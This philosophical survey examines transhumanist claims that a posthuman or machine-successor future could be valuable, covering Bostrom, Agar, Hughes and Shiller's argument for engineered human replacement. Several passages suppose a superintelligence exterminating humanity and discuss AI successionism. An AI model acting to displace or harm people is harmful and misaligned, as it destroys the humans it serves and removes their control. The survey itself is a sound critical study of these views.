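# The value of a future without humans: transhumanist arguments and their critics

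## What a future without humans can mean

Some transhumanists hold that a future without human beings could still be valuable, even grand, if posthumans or artificial minds lived in it. This claim belongs to a young field of ethics that asks whether human extinction would be bad and, if so, why. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. A posthuman is a being whose capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it no longer clearly counts as human. "A future without humans" could describe a dead planet, a world of our genetically altered descendants, or a machine civilisation that began by killing us. The transhumanist claim is hard to assess without specifying which is meant, because a person can find one of these futures acceptable and another monstrous.

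### What transhumanists mean by "posthuman"

The biologist Julian Huxley gave the word "transhumanism" a mild sense when he proposed it as the name of a new belief in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. He wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself" through education, better towns, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development. This did not involve humans disappearing. But Huxley also expected an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a member of an extinct early human species, and this comparison is in tension with "remaining man".

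Max More, the philosopher who set out the modern doctrine in 1990, dropped the reservation. His transhumanists seek the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form", which makes the human form one stage in the history of intelligent life. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* argues that human nature has no "claim on our allegiance", and that by applying technology to ourselves we can become something that "human" no longer accurately describes. More's posthumans would be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, would think far more powerfully than we do, and would have emotions closer to the ones they would choose. According to More, the movement coined the word "transhumanism" for itself years before Huxley's usage came to light, which may explain why the two senses differ so much.

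The fullest statement is *What is Transhumanism?*, a long set of questions and answers from Humanity+, the movement's main organisation, that dozens of contributors have revised since 1998. It states that a posthuman could be a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence, an enhanced upload (a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer), or a person whose many small augmentations add up to a profound one. It also states that "posthuman" does not imply "that there are no humans anymore". The definition of transhumanism therefore does not commit anyone to the disappearance of humans. Only some transhumanists make the further claim that a future without humans could be grand.

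### Four futures

"Humanity" can mean the species *Homo sapiens* (the narrow sense) or that species together with its posthuman descendants (the broad sense). In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, distinguishes two corresponding kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist for good, with or without successors. Final extinction happens when the species ceases to exist and leaves no successors. All four futures below end in terminal extinction, but only the empty world ends in final extinction.

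| Future | Does narrow humanity survive? | Does broad humanity survive? | Does it involve killing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | No | No | Only if the end is violent |
| Transformation | No, once the last unmodified people have died | Yes | None needed |
| Replacement by minds built from scratch | No | Disputed | Possibly of everyone, possibly of no one |
| Coexistence, then slow human decline | For a time | Yes, if the posthumans descend from humans | None needed |

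Humans could disappear without violence. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses the philosopher David Benatar's distinction between "killing-extinction" and "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children. Dying-extinction could happen even if some people kept having children, as long as fertility stayed below the replacement level. Once the population fell below some minimum, which estimates put at anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people, it would lack the genetic diversity to recover. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants this kind of extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group, has instead urged radicals to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens. Transhumanists consider an empty world a catastrophe however it comes about, because it rules out a posthuman future, and they want to distinguish it from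 their own vision of a future without humans.

In a transformation, humans or their children gradually become posthuman. Torres imagines genetic engineering that produces a new species within one or two generations, perhaps with computer links to the brain and no death from old age, after which the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out without any crime being committed. Nick Bostrom, the best-known academic philosopher of transhumanism, has argued that such a change need not be a catastrophe in any sense, since the biological concept of a species may not correspond to anything we have reason to value. Uploading is a borderline case, because it is a transformation if the person survives the move to a computer but looks more like replacement if the procedure destroys the person and starts up a copy.

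If machines replace humans, they might kill them all, or humans might dwindle quietly after the machines arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children*, foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and was cheerful about it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to artificial creatures with better lives. AI successionism, the view that artificial minds are humanity's rightful heirs, favours such a replacement.

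Whether broad humanity would survive a replacement depends on whose definition is used. Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres points out that an artificial superintelligence that exterminated us would meet that description, so "human extinction" in Bostrom's sense would not have occurred. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a stricter definition, which includes only descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. A machine that kills everyone and then makes paperclips forever, to use the stock example, would probably not count under their definition. It would still be a successor in the sense that it comes after us and takes our place, so there would be no final extinction. Torres calls cases like this, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, "normative extinction".

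Coexistence sounds the gentlest of the four. Humanity+ describes a continuum of modified and unmodified people, with secluded communities for those who prefer traditional ways of life. Torres suspects that posthumans might keep "legacy humans" as we keep sheep or dogs. Under either arrangement, humans could slowly die out if they had too few children, and a visitor who arrived afterwards might be unable to tell the result from a replacement. Even if nobody was killed, it would matter morally whether the last humans had few children because they wanted few or because posthumans had taken the land and energy they needed to raise more.

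### Going extinct and being extinct

Three of these futures can reach much the same state through different processes, so there is reason to judge the process and the state separately. Going extinct is the process by which the species ends, and being extinct is the condition that follows. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) illustrates the difference with two people who agree that extinction by pandemic would be bad. One is thinking only of the suffering and early deaths of some eight billion people. The other also counts everyone who would then never be born, which the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated could be 500 trillion people over the next ten million years.

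Derek Parfit gave this disagreement its classic form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because only the second would eliminate humanity's entire future. In Torres's terms, Parfit holds a "further-loss view": being extinct is bad in addition to whatever is bad about going extinct. On an "equivalence view", which Torres accepts with some qualifications, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad, so the outcome would not be bad if everyone freely chose to remain childless. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already taken the opposite view in the nineteenth century, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest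 of conceivable crimes".

The possibility of successors changes how these views divide. If being extinct is bad because it wipes out future well-being, successors who fared well could make up the loss, perhaps many times over. If only the process of going extinct can be bad, a transformation in which nobody suffers or dies early isn't bad either. People on both sides of Parfit's question can therefore accept a peaceful end of *Homo sapiens*. Anyone who still objects has to hold that something about humans in particular is worth keeping. Samuel Scheffler's further-loss view could support that objection. He lists things that would vanish with us, from singing and dancing to friendship and hilarious jokes, but the list supports the objection only if successors would not sing or joke, or if it would not be the same when they did.

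### What we value in humans decides what counts as extinction

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, argues that disputes about extinction turn on what we take humanity to be, and that this in turn depends on what we value about humans. On the simplest definition humanity is all living human beings, and it goes extinct when the last one dies, as the dodo did. Finneron-Burns tests the definition against three cases in which the species survives:

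- **Last Man Standing.** A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but cannot rebuild the population.
- **The Stupid Virus.** An infection removes people's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science.
- **Hell on Earth.** Everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government.

She suspects most of us would say that in each case humanity is over, or at least that whatever made it worth preserving is gone. The virus is the most persuasive of the three. With two survivors, humanity seems about to end rather than already over, and people have lived in misery for much of history without ceasing to be human. But one convincing case is enough to show that many of us mean more by "humanity" than living members of a species.

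The argument also works against anyone attached to the species. If we care about reason, culture, achievement and flourishing, then humanity could carry on without a single human being, because uploads or conscious machines could have all of these. Bostrom accepts this, as does Toby Ord, who writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his sense should include them. Finneron-Burns disagrees. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

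Her definition fits ordinary speech better than Bostrom's, under which a machine could murder every person alive without causing human extinction. But it does less to settle the ethical question. A transhumanist could accept her use of "humanity", agree that humanity would be extinct, and still maintain that the successors' world was a good one. To get from her definition to "no better", Finneron-Burns needs a reason why human bodies matter. She sketches an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams that it matters *to us* that humans do the thinking and the singing, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. She doesn't survey how widely people share this feeling, and even a widespread feeling may be a poor guide to which future is better.

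### Posthumanism and antihumanism

"Posthuman" is also used in university humanities departments, in a different sense. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, calls it an umbrella term for many different movements and finds that the loose usage confuses experts as well as lay readers. Academic posthumanism mainly criticizes the idea of "Man" as a unique and superior form of life. It doesn't require a new species or predict that humans will vanish, so the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles could title her 1999 book *How We Became Posthuman*, in the past tense. Wirtz (2021), in *The Hidden Religious Dimension of Posthumanism*, agrees with Ferrando that academic posthumanism and transhumanism have many connections but need a sharp distinction, since transhumanists are concerned with enhancing humans by technology. Humanity+ holds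 that becoming posthuman requires radical changes to brains and bodies, and treats the notion that we could do it by thinking of ourselves differently as a corruption of the term.

Antihumanism is closer to the present subject, because antihumanists do contemplate the end of the species. The critic Adam Kirsch compares antihumanists with transhumanists in *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay in The American Scholar adapted from his book *The Revolt Against Humanity*. The antihumanists he describes think that our destructiveness makes us less deserving of existence than animals, plants or even rocks. They would see no tragedy in a world without people, even if nothing replaced us, and those who campaign for voluntary extinction want such a world. Kirsch pictures humanity on a crumbling mountain ledge, from which antihumanists expect us to fall. He writes that transhumanists also expect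 *Homo sapiens* to disappear, but "by climbing instead of falling", and that they look forward to it.

The image captures the difference in mood and in what each side hopes will come next, but it overstates how much transhumanists agree. Max More denies that progress is inevitable, and Humanity+ plans for a society in which posthumans and unmodified humans live side by side. Kirsch's sentence is true of Moravec and of others who think it is time for the species to end. Torres would call such people pro-extinctionists, meaning that they think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, with or without successors. Torres also makes this charge against transhumanism itself when "humanity" means only our species.

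### Valuable, better, grand

Supporters of a posthuman future often claim that it would contain value, that it would be better than a human future, and that it would be grand, without distinguishing these claims. Each can be true when the others are false.

A future contains value if something in it is good. Much of what we call valuable is good only for what it leads to, as a tractor is good for the harvest. With no humans left, machines could not be valuable for serving them, so anyone who calls the machines' world valuable must find something in it that has final value, meaning value for its own sake. Opponents use the same notion. The philosopher Johann Frick, whose definition Finneron-Burns discusses, claims that humanity has final value because of its capacities for language, rational thought, moral sensitivity and art. One can grant final value to both humans and their successors without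 contradiction.

One future can be better than another without being good. Torres notes that Simon Knutsson, a philosopher whose main moral concern is reducing suffering, considers an empty world the best possible world but would not call it good. A posthuman world might also hold a great deal of value and still be worse than the human world it displaces. Whether it is worse depends on which human world we compare it with. It would be easy to improve on the present world, prolonged with all its disease and poverty, but harder to improve on a world in which unmodified humans had the successors' technology. Shiller's case for replacement needs the successors' world to be significantly better, not merely good.

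Grandeur is greatness of scale, achievement, variety or duration that calls for awe. Ord writes of trillions of years ahead of us, and some philosophers who prioritise the very long term estimate that the reachable universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Such numbers may well inspire awe, but size and duration don't make a future good, since the paperclip machine could spread as far and last as long as any posthuman civilisation. A few thousand contented posthumans on a single island would be a good thing but would have little grandeur.

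## Why posthuman lives might be better than human ones

Anyone who thinks a world of posthumans would be better than a world of humans needs some reason to believe that posthumans could have better lives. Nick Bostrom has made the most careful case for this, first in a short essay, *Transhumanist Values*, and then at greater length in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom 2008). The later paper argues that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman. Bostrom grants that other posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are. He also sets aside whether we could create posthumans, what it would cost and what it would do to society, so his conclusions are about what would be worth having if we could get it safely.

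### The space of possible lives

Bostrom calls a set of capacities, together with other general features of a life, a "mode of being". Far more modes of being would be open to someone with posthuman capacities than to someone with present human ones. A lifespan of several centuries has room for more courses of life than one of eighty years, a stronger mind could think thoughts and follow musical structures that we cannot, and someone with a different brain might feel emotions that our brains cannot produce. Bostrom asks why, apart from a lack of imagination, anyone should suppose that the best lives are all among those open to humans now.

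Bostrom compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and comes back with news of plains, lakes, forests and the sea. Nobody has explored this land, but the tribe could reasonably expect a place so large to hold enormously valuable resources. He thinks the size and variety of the space of possible posthuman lives give us a similar reason to expect great values there, and so a reason to explore it.

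If posthumans could do everything humans can and more, their best possible life would be at least as good as ours. But their worst could be far worse, since a mind that can feel more can presumably suffer more, and for longer. The larger range of possible lives therefore supports the claim that some posthuman lives would be very good, which is all that Bostrom's first thesis requires. It doesn't show how common such lives are or how likely we are to find one. The sage had seen lakes and forests, and the villagers already knew what water and timber were good for. We have no such experience of posthuman life, so to make it attractive Bostrom has to describe something in it that we can recognise as good.

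### Healthspan, cognition and emotion

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being that has at least one of three capacities to a degree far beyond what a present human could reach without new technology. The first is healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. The second is cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour. The third is emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people. On this definition, an otherwise ordinary person who stayed vigorous to the age of 500 would be posthuman, though Bostrom allows that such a person might also be human.

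Bostrom argues that we already value these capacities so highly that it would be odd to refuse more of them. He cites some data on healthspan. In one American survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said it would be worth living that long even if they had to diet, exercise, avoid alcohol and stress, and not smoke. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as an idle game and give the answer that sounds wise. He puts more trust in the answers of people who are already old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve.

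This is good evidence that an extra year is worth having at 90, but weaker evidence about the 300th year, which nobody has lived. Bostrom answers, in one of the two letters in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), that cancer does not become acceptable after some fixed number of years. He estimates that eliminating lethal diseases would raise life expectancy to roughly a thousand years if other causes of death stayed constant. Fulfilling the ordinary wish not to fall ill would then produce a posthuman lifespan.

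Bostrom's argument about cognition relies on the observation that gifted people are at least as eager to improve as everyone else. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a skilled musician seems to want further musical ability at least as much as an unskilled one does. He expects this would hold even in solitary confinement, where nobody could win money or esteem by improving. He argues that if gains in ability keep their worth up to the top of the human range, they are unlikely to become worthless just beyond it. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that some people may have become skilled because they were unusually keen to begin with, in which case their eagerness does not show that they know better what skill is worth.

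Emotion is the hardest of the three, because people disagree about which emotional character is best. Bostrom suggests that there may be valuable feelings we cannot have, and that we may be like children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He does not insist that posthuman emotions are possible.

Bostrom also imagines what becoming posthuman might be like. At first your knee stops hurting, you concentrate better, and you give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. By your 170th birthday you are listening to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". The early changes are attractive for familiar reasons. Bostrom says how much better the later music is but not what it is like, and he concedes that our ability to imagine posthuman life trails off at about this point.

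### Values we have not yet met

How could something we cannot imagine be valuable for us already? Bostrom's answer draws on a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis, which runs roughly as follows:

Something is a value for you if and only if you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

The theory ties value to the valuer's own dispositions, so it does not require values that exist independently of valuers. Something is a value for you if you would want it once you were fully acquainted with it, and you may be wrong about that or have no idea. Romantic love can be a value for an eight-year-old boy who finds it disgusting. Bostrom argues that some posthuman experiences may likewise be values for us, given our current dispositions, even though we would have to become posthuman to appreciate them. If so, exploring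 posthuman ways of being would not mean giving up our values for someone else's.

Bostrom uses Lewis's theory as an illustration and accepts that it faces well-known challenges. A particularly awkward difficulty here is that perfect acquaintance with posthuman music may require a posthuman ear and brain, and acquiring them may change what a person wants. It would then be unclear whether the test measures what the person wanted before the change or after it. The theory also doesn't settle which posthuman experiences would pass the test. It shows that there could be values for us beyond our present reach, but not that there are any.

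In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) argues that we need the same kind of reasons to become posthuman that someone who has never tried kite-surfing can have to try it. They may know that it is safe and looks fun, and that they like flying and taking risks. For us to have such reasons, he thinks, posthuman lives must be continuous enough with ours for us to compare the two, and must realise widely shared values. He concludes that Bostrom cannot meet these requirements and that posthumanity is an unintelligible idea with no moral force.

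Vaccari's objection goes too far when applied to healthspan, since another century of good health is at least as intelligible as kite-surfing. The objection is stronger against the remote parts of the posthuman space, where experiences would be least like ours. This is awkward for Bostrom, because his argument from the size of the space implies that many of the undiscovered values lie there, and we have the least reason to count those values in advance.

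### Being posthuman and becoming posthuman

A posthuman life could be very good for whoever had it and still not benefit you, if you could not survive the change. Bostrom uses an example to keep these two theses apart. Suppose the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, and that Bloggs agrees. It does not follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He would lose his memories, goals and whole personality, and might cease to exist while a second Haydn took his place.

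The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that a person could survive becoming posthuman without losing everything. The case is strongest if the changes add new capacities without removing old ones, if they come gradually, and if the person freely chooses each step and keeps her memories, many of her desires and her friends. The bioethicist Walter Glannon has objected that memories and intentions could not preserve a person's identity over a life of 200 years or more. Bostrom replies that by this standard it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults do not remember being small children and small children do not make plans for decades ahead. If people normally matured into posthumans, he says, we would consider it a misfortune not to.

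The comparison with growing up is more helpful for judging whether a person would survive becoming posthuman than whether they would benefit from it. Adults can look back and say that growing up was worth it, but nobody can yet say this about becoming posthuman.

Bostrom also considers the objection that the good life for a creature depends on its kind. A thriving clover does as well as a thriving rhododendron, so it would gain nothing by becoming a rhododendron, and perhaps the same is true of humans and posthumans. He answers that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions, and these may include things that only a posthuman can have. He allows that becoming posthuman may still be bad for some people, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who cannot bear the thought of a posthuman husband.

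Both theses are about how well a life goes for the person living it, and neither implies that humans should disappear. Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have equal moral status, leaves out judgments about the value of whole worlds, and does not suppose that posthumans would live only among themselves. His second thesis gives present people a reason to object to replacement, since someone displaced by machines would get none of the benefits. Concluding that successors should take our place would require adding up the value of lives across whole populations, which Bostrom does not do here.

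### Agar's species-relativism

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has written two books against radical enhancement, *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises our abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. For example, genetic changes that let you run like an elite athlete would be moderate, while changes that let you run like a cheetah would be radical.

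Agar bases his case on species-relativism, the view that an experience or way of existing that members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another. On this view, humans are right to treasure human things, and a posthuman who found the same things worthless could also be right. Agar does not extend this to cultures, because he thinks boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. He does not deny that different species can share some moral experiences, such as pain.

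The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), reconstructs the case against radical enhancement in five steps:

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and should not pursue what fails to.
2. What members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who do not belong to the human species.
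4. So radical enhancement may create beings whose experiences and ways of existing lack value for humans.
5. So we should not pursue radical enhancement.

Agar uses the precautionary principle to get from the fourth step, a claim about what may happen, to the fifth, a claim about what we should do. The principle is that if a policy has even a small chance of a particularly bad outcome, we should not pursue it until its defenders show that the outcome will not arise. Danaher, following the philosopher Neil Manson, points out that the principle is only a template, so someone has to decide which outcomes count as damage, how well established the policy's link to them must be, and what remedy to adopt. If we count the permanent loss of Bostrom's undiscovered values as damage, the principle can just as easily support further exploration.

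The third step is doubtful too. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to breeding. Blackford thinks these barriers would be mostly psychological. Ageless people might prefer to marry each other, much as wealthy people in Hollywood do, without cutting themselves off from the rest of us. Agar's argument also depends little on the boundary between species. Blackford points out that Agar's main worries about very long lives, such as people becoming terrified of death or losing their attachment to those they love, could come true even if long-lived people kept having children with everyone else.

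Agar has a better objection to Bostrom, which does not depend on where that boundary lies. Dogs have a far keener sense of smell than we do, but we do not conclude that we should adopt any of their values, and Agar asks why posthumans' superior minds should oblige us to adopt theirs. In his letter, Bostrom agrees that we need not defer to posthumans, who might be brilliant and morally corrupt. But he claims that if we examine our own values, we will find some, such as health and, less obviously, music, that we could realise in full only with posthuman capacities.

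### The cellist's choice

Suppose a cellist who has devoted her life to Bach and Schubert is offered a mind with a far finer ear and a far larger memory for musical structure. She would enjoy new music more than she has ever enjoyed anything, but all human music would seem as trivial to her as a doorbell. Should she accept?

A species-relativist can say that she is right to love Schubert and that posthuman music, however wonderful for the being who would hear it, gives her no reason to become that being. If she changed anyway, she would probably be glad afterwards, but Agar would give this little weight because the change would also have altered the standards by which she judged it.

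Bostrom denies that this loss is necessary. Someone who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg, he writes, may still delight in folk songs or birdsong, and if posthumans did lose their taste for simple things, they could create new cultural riches. The remark about Schoenberg is true of many listeners, but the cellist has been offered a change in which she would lose the music she loves now, and she doubts that new riches would make up for it. On Lewis's theory, her question is whether she would want to want the new music, even if it meant losing the old, if she knew both perfectly and was thinking clearly. She cannot find out without accepting the new mind, and another cellist might answer differently.

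I would be a mistake to treat the greater pleasure as settling the matter, and to that extent the case favours Agar.

But the argument doesn't depend on a change of species. A teenager who loves pop songs and trains as a classical musician may come to find the songs thin, and few people would tell him not to train. Blackford lists becoming an expert on classical music among the everyday choices that change a person's values. He thinks radical enhancement is different because nobody has yet been through it. Unlike the student, who can ask his teachers, the cellist has nobody to tell her what the change is like. Blackford therefore recommends trying moderate enhancement first, with pauses to take stock, which would let the cellist stop if Schubert began to bore her.

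### Hughes's reply

James Hughes, a transhumanist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), was one of four people Agar singled out for criticism in *Humanity's End*. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes still rejects Agar's case against enhancing humans, but now thinks it works against a different target.

Agar's argument requires a sharp break between humans and whatever comes next, and Hughes sees none. Eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants have changed what human bodies can do without creating a species with separate interests. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhancement would also happen one person at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate.

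Hughes argues that machine minds are different because they could vary far more widely than the minds mammalian evolution has produced. He adds that superintelligent machines are arriving all at once and are opaque even to the people who build them. Agar feared beings with alien interests and incomprehensible power, who would rule over us even if they meant well. Hughes thinks this description fits artificial superintelligence in almost every respect, and he uses it against the AI successionists. He proposes a "conservative immigration policy" that would let machines gain legal and political standing as they earned our trust, rather than excluding them forever.

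The part of this reply that concerns humans is weaker than it looks. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so eyeglasses and pacemakers are not counterexamples to his view, but many small enhancements can add up to a large change. Hughes himself asked in his 2007 letter whether it would be acceptable for posthumans to remove all fellow-feeling for mere humans, which suggests that human ancestry does not guarantee solidarity. Gradual change does, however, give people time to notice a loss of fellow-feeling and stop it.

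His case against machines is persuasive as a warning about power. It has less to do with species-relativism, which concerns whether the lives of other beings have value for us. A harmless machine civilisation in a distant galaxy could still be full of experiences that mean nothing to any human. Hughes, who does not believe in moral facts independent of us, says it makes no difference from the universe's perspective who wins. He prefers a morality centred on the kinds of consciousness that create morality, of which we know only one so far.

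### Judging posthuman lives from here

In *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (2016), the bioethicist Søren Holm concludes that it is close to impossible to judge whether a posthuman future would be ethically desirable. He surveys the ways humans might become posthuman and the problems of deciding whether the result would be good.

Posthuman lives are hard to compare with human ones because we have no posthumans to observe, we can imagine only a little of what their lives might be like, and the word "posthuman" covers everything from a healthy 200-year-old to a mind with emotions we have no names for. Some comparisons are easier than others. We can say with some confidence that a life without dementia is better than the same life with it, because we know what dementia takes away, but we can't say much about a life built around an art form that no human could perceive.

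Holm's conclusion would not refute Bostrom's two theses, which are only that some posthuman lives would be good and that becoming posthuman could be good for us. But it would make them much less useful as a guide to action, because we could know that the enormous range of possible lives includes excellent ones without knowing that any particular technology leads towards them. Agar faces the same problem when he maintains that posthuman existence would be inferior to human existence by human standards, since this too is a judgment about lives that nobody has seen.

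### Transhumanism and misanthropy

Some critics think the wish to become posthuman comes from a low opinion of humans. The philosopher Ian James Kidd makes a measured version of this charge in *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, an essay for the website Daily Philosophy. He uses "misanthropy" to mean a negative moral verdict on humankind as a whole rather than hatred of people, so a misanthrope can still be fond of individuals. Kidd argues that many transhumanists share this verdict. They think greed, cruelty and bad reasoning come from features that make us human, such as our bodily appetites and primate inheritance, so no political reform or moral teaching could remove them. On this view, if humans cannot become much better, the morally best world will have no humans in it.

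The philosopher Michael Hauskeller goes further and suggests that transhumanism may rest on hatred of the whole human race. Blackford finds little evidence for this. People can be dissatisfied with disease, disability and violent aggression, and want to change them, without hating anyone. Hauskeller also makes a more careful complaint, discussed in a commentary published by IEET, that extreme optimism about the posthuman future brings extreme pessimism about the present. He cites the epigraph to Bostrom's paper, in which the eighteenth-century bishop George Berkeley imagines being an angel for an hour and then returning to human life with more loathing than we would now feel on entering a dungeon.

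Bostrom's argument does not depend on the bleak epigraph. The villagers can explore the country beyond the ridge without despising their valley, and a good life remains good even if a better one is possible. Kidd's charge also concerns our morals, whereas most of Bostrom's evidence concerns health, intelligence and enjoyment. His charge best fits transhumanists who think our vices are incurable. Bostrom's reasons for becoming posthuman are compatible with humans remaining in the world, but someone who accepts the misanthropic verdict would see their absence as part of the improvement.

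## From better lives to the replacement of humans

If posthumans would have better lives than ours, that is a reason to want some of them in the world, but not by itself a reason to replace humans. The case for replacement also requires that humans and their successors would compete for the same land, energy and materials, and that these should go to whoever would live best with them. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* recounts that Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky both suggested that artificial successors might be a desirable replacement for us. Derek Shiller turned this suggestion into an argument with stated premises.

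### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the defects that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
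3. So we will be able to create artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives and who use resources more efficiently.
4. Resources are finite, and whatever sustains humans could sustain these creatures instead.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, for instance if each generation were much smaller than the one before.
6. If we can make future generations much better off, and the cost to us is comparatively low, we should do it, even when our choice alters who will exist. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
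7. So once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to creating and sustaining them.

Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds. He claims only that replacing ourselves is the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, and he leaves open whether it is a duty. He rules out forcing the change on living people, does not ask anyone to commit suicide, and would not stop anyone from having natural children. He adds that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. In a footnote, however, he goes further and finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth too, since wild animals lead desperate lives and use resources that happier creatures could have.

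The argument depends mostly on the Future Beneficence Principle, which says what we should do. The premises before it are predictions about technology and about how humanity might end, and someone could accept them all without concluding that we should do anything. The principle also has to apply to machines as much as to great-grandchildren, so that building a different kind of creature counts as improving the lives of "future generations".

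Shiller defends the principle by pairing it with one that most people already accept: we should not benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist. He uses the example of global warming. Large policies alter which people are born, so many of those who suffer in a hotter world will owe their existence to the policies that heated it. They can't complain that those policies made them worse off. Most of us still think the policies wrong, which suggests that we care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller then asks why we should be forbidden to lower future well-being but free not to raise it. When every option brings different individuals into existence, no option raises or lowers anyone's well-being, and we can only compare better and worse futures. He adds that almost every far-reaching policy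 will harm somebody in the distant future, so if benefits could never make up for such harms, we could adopt hardly any policies.

That last argument shows that benefits to future people must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. Someone could give harms three times the weight of equal benefits and still approve of many policies. Heating the planet could instead be wrong because it leaves people without safety, food or a habitable home. Humans who live decent lives a thousand years from now will lack none of these, and it is hard to see whom we would wrong by leaving them as our successors instead of happier machines. On this explanation, we owe future generations decent lives, but not the best lives anyone could engineer. Shiller deliberately gives no account of why we have obligations to future generations, so he has no grounds for ruling this explanation out.

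### Could humans improve instead?

Shiller considers the reply that we could use medicine and genetics to remove our own defects, which is close to what Bostrom hopes for. He answers that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space, while an artificial population might need much less.

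The first part of this answer is a guess about engineering. If it is wrong, present people could share in the improvement instead of being replaced, and Shiller would have to show that artificial creatures would live better than the best beings we could become. The point about resources is harder to avoid, although it would not apply to humans who moved their minds to computers.

Shiller also considers whether human imperfections add something to life or to the world. If obstacles make achievements worthwhile, he replies, we can give artificial creatures the right obstacles, and we would be very lucky if we already had the ideal amount of misery. If humans add to the world's diversity, artificial creatures could be far more varied, and we could still keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. This concession changes the conclusion, because humans would survive and Shiller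 would be arguing about who should get most of the resources instead of about extinction.

Shiller invites sceptics to treat his argument as a *reductio*, a proof that at least one of its assumptions must be false. He sees three natural places to resist:

- artificial minds may be impossible, or we may never know whether we have made one;
- humans may have a value that nothing else can replace;
- we may owe future generations very little.

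He calls the last of these an extreme view with few supporters. A person can owe future generations a great deal, including a stable climate and working institutions, without having a duty to be replaced by someone happier.

### Rueda's principle of the best interests of posthumanity

The philosopher Rueda examines a similar argument about biological descendants in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*. Heritable genetic changes could accumulate over a very long time until enhanced people could no longer have children with unenhanced ones and so formed a new species. In this report's terms, this is a transformation, though one people might pursue on purpose.

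Rueda starts from the ethicist Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence, which Shiller also draws on. Under this principle, prospective parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best prospects. It applies only to people who are going to have children anyway. Rueda thinks humanity as a whole meets this condition, since most people want there to be further generations. He extends the principle to the whole species as the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, which is a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than what came before.

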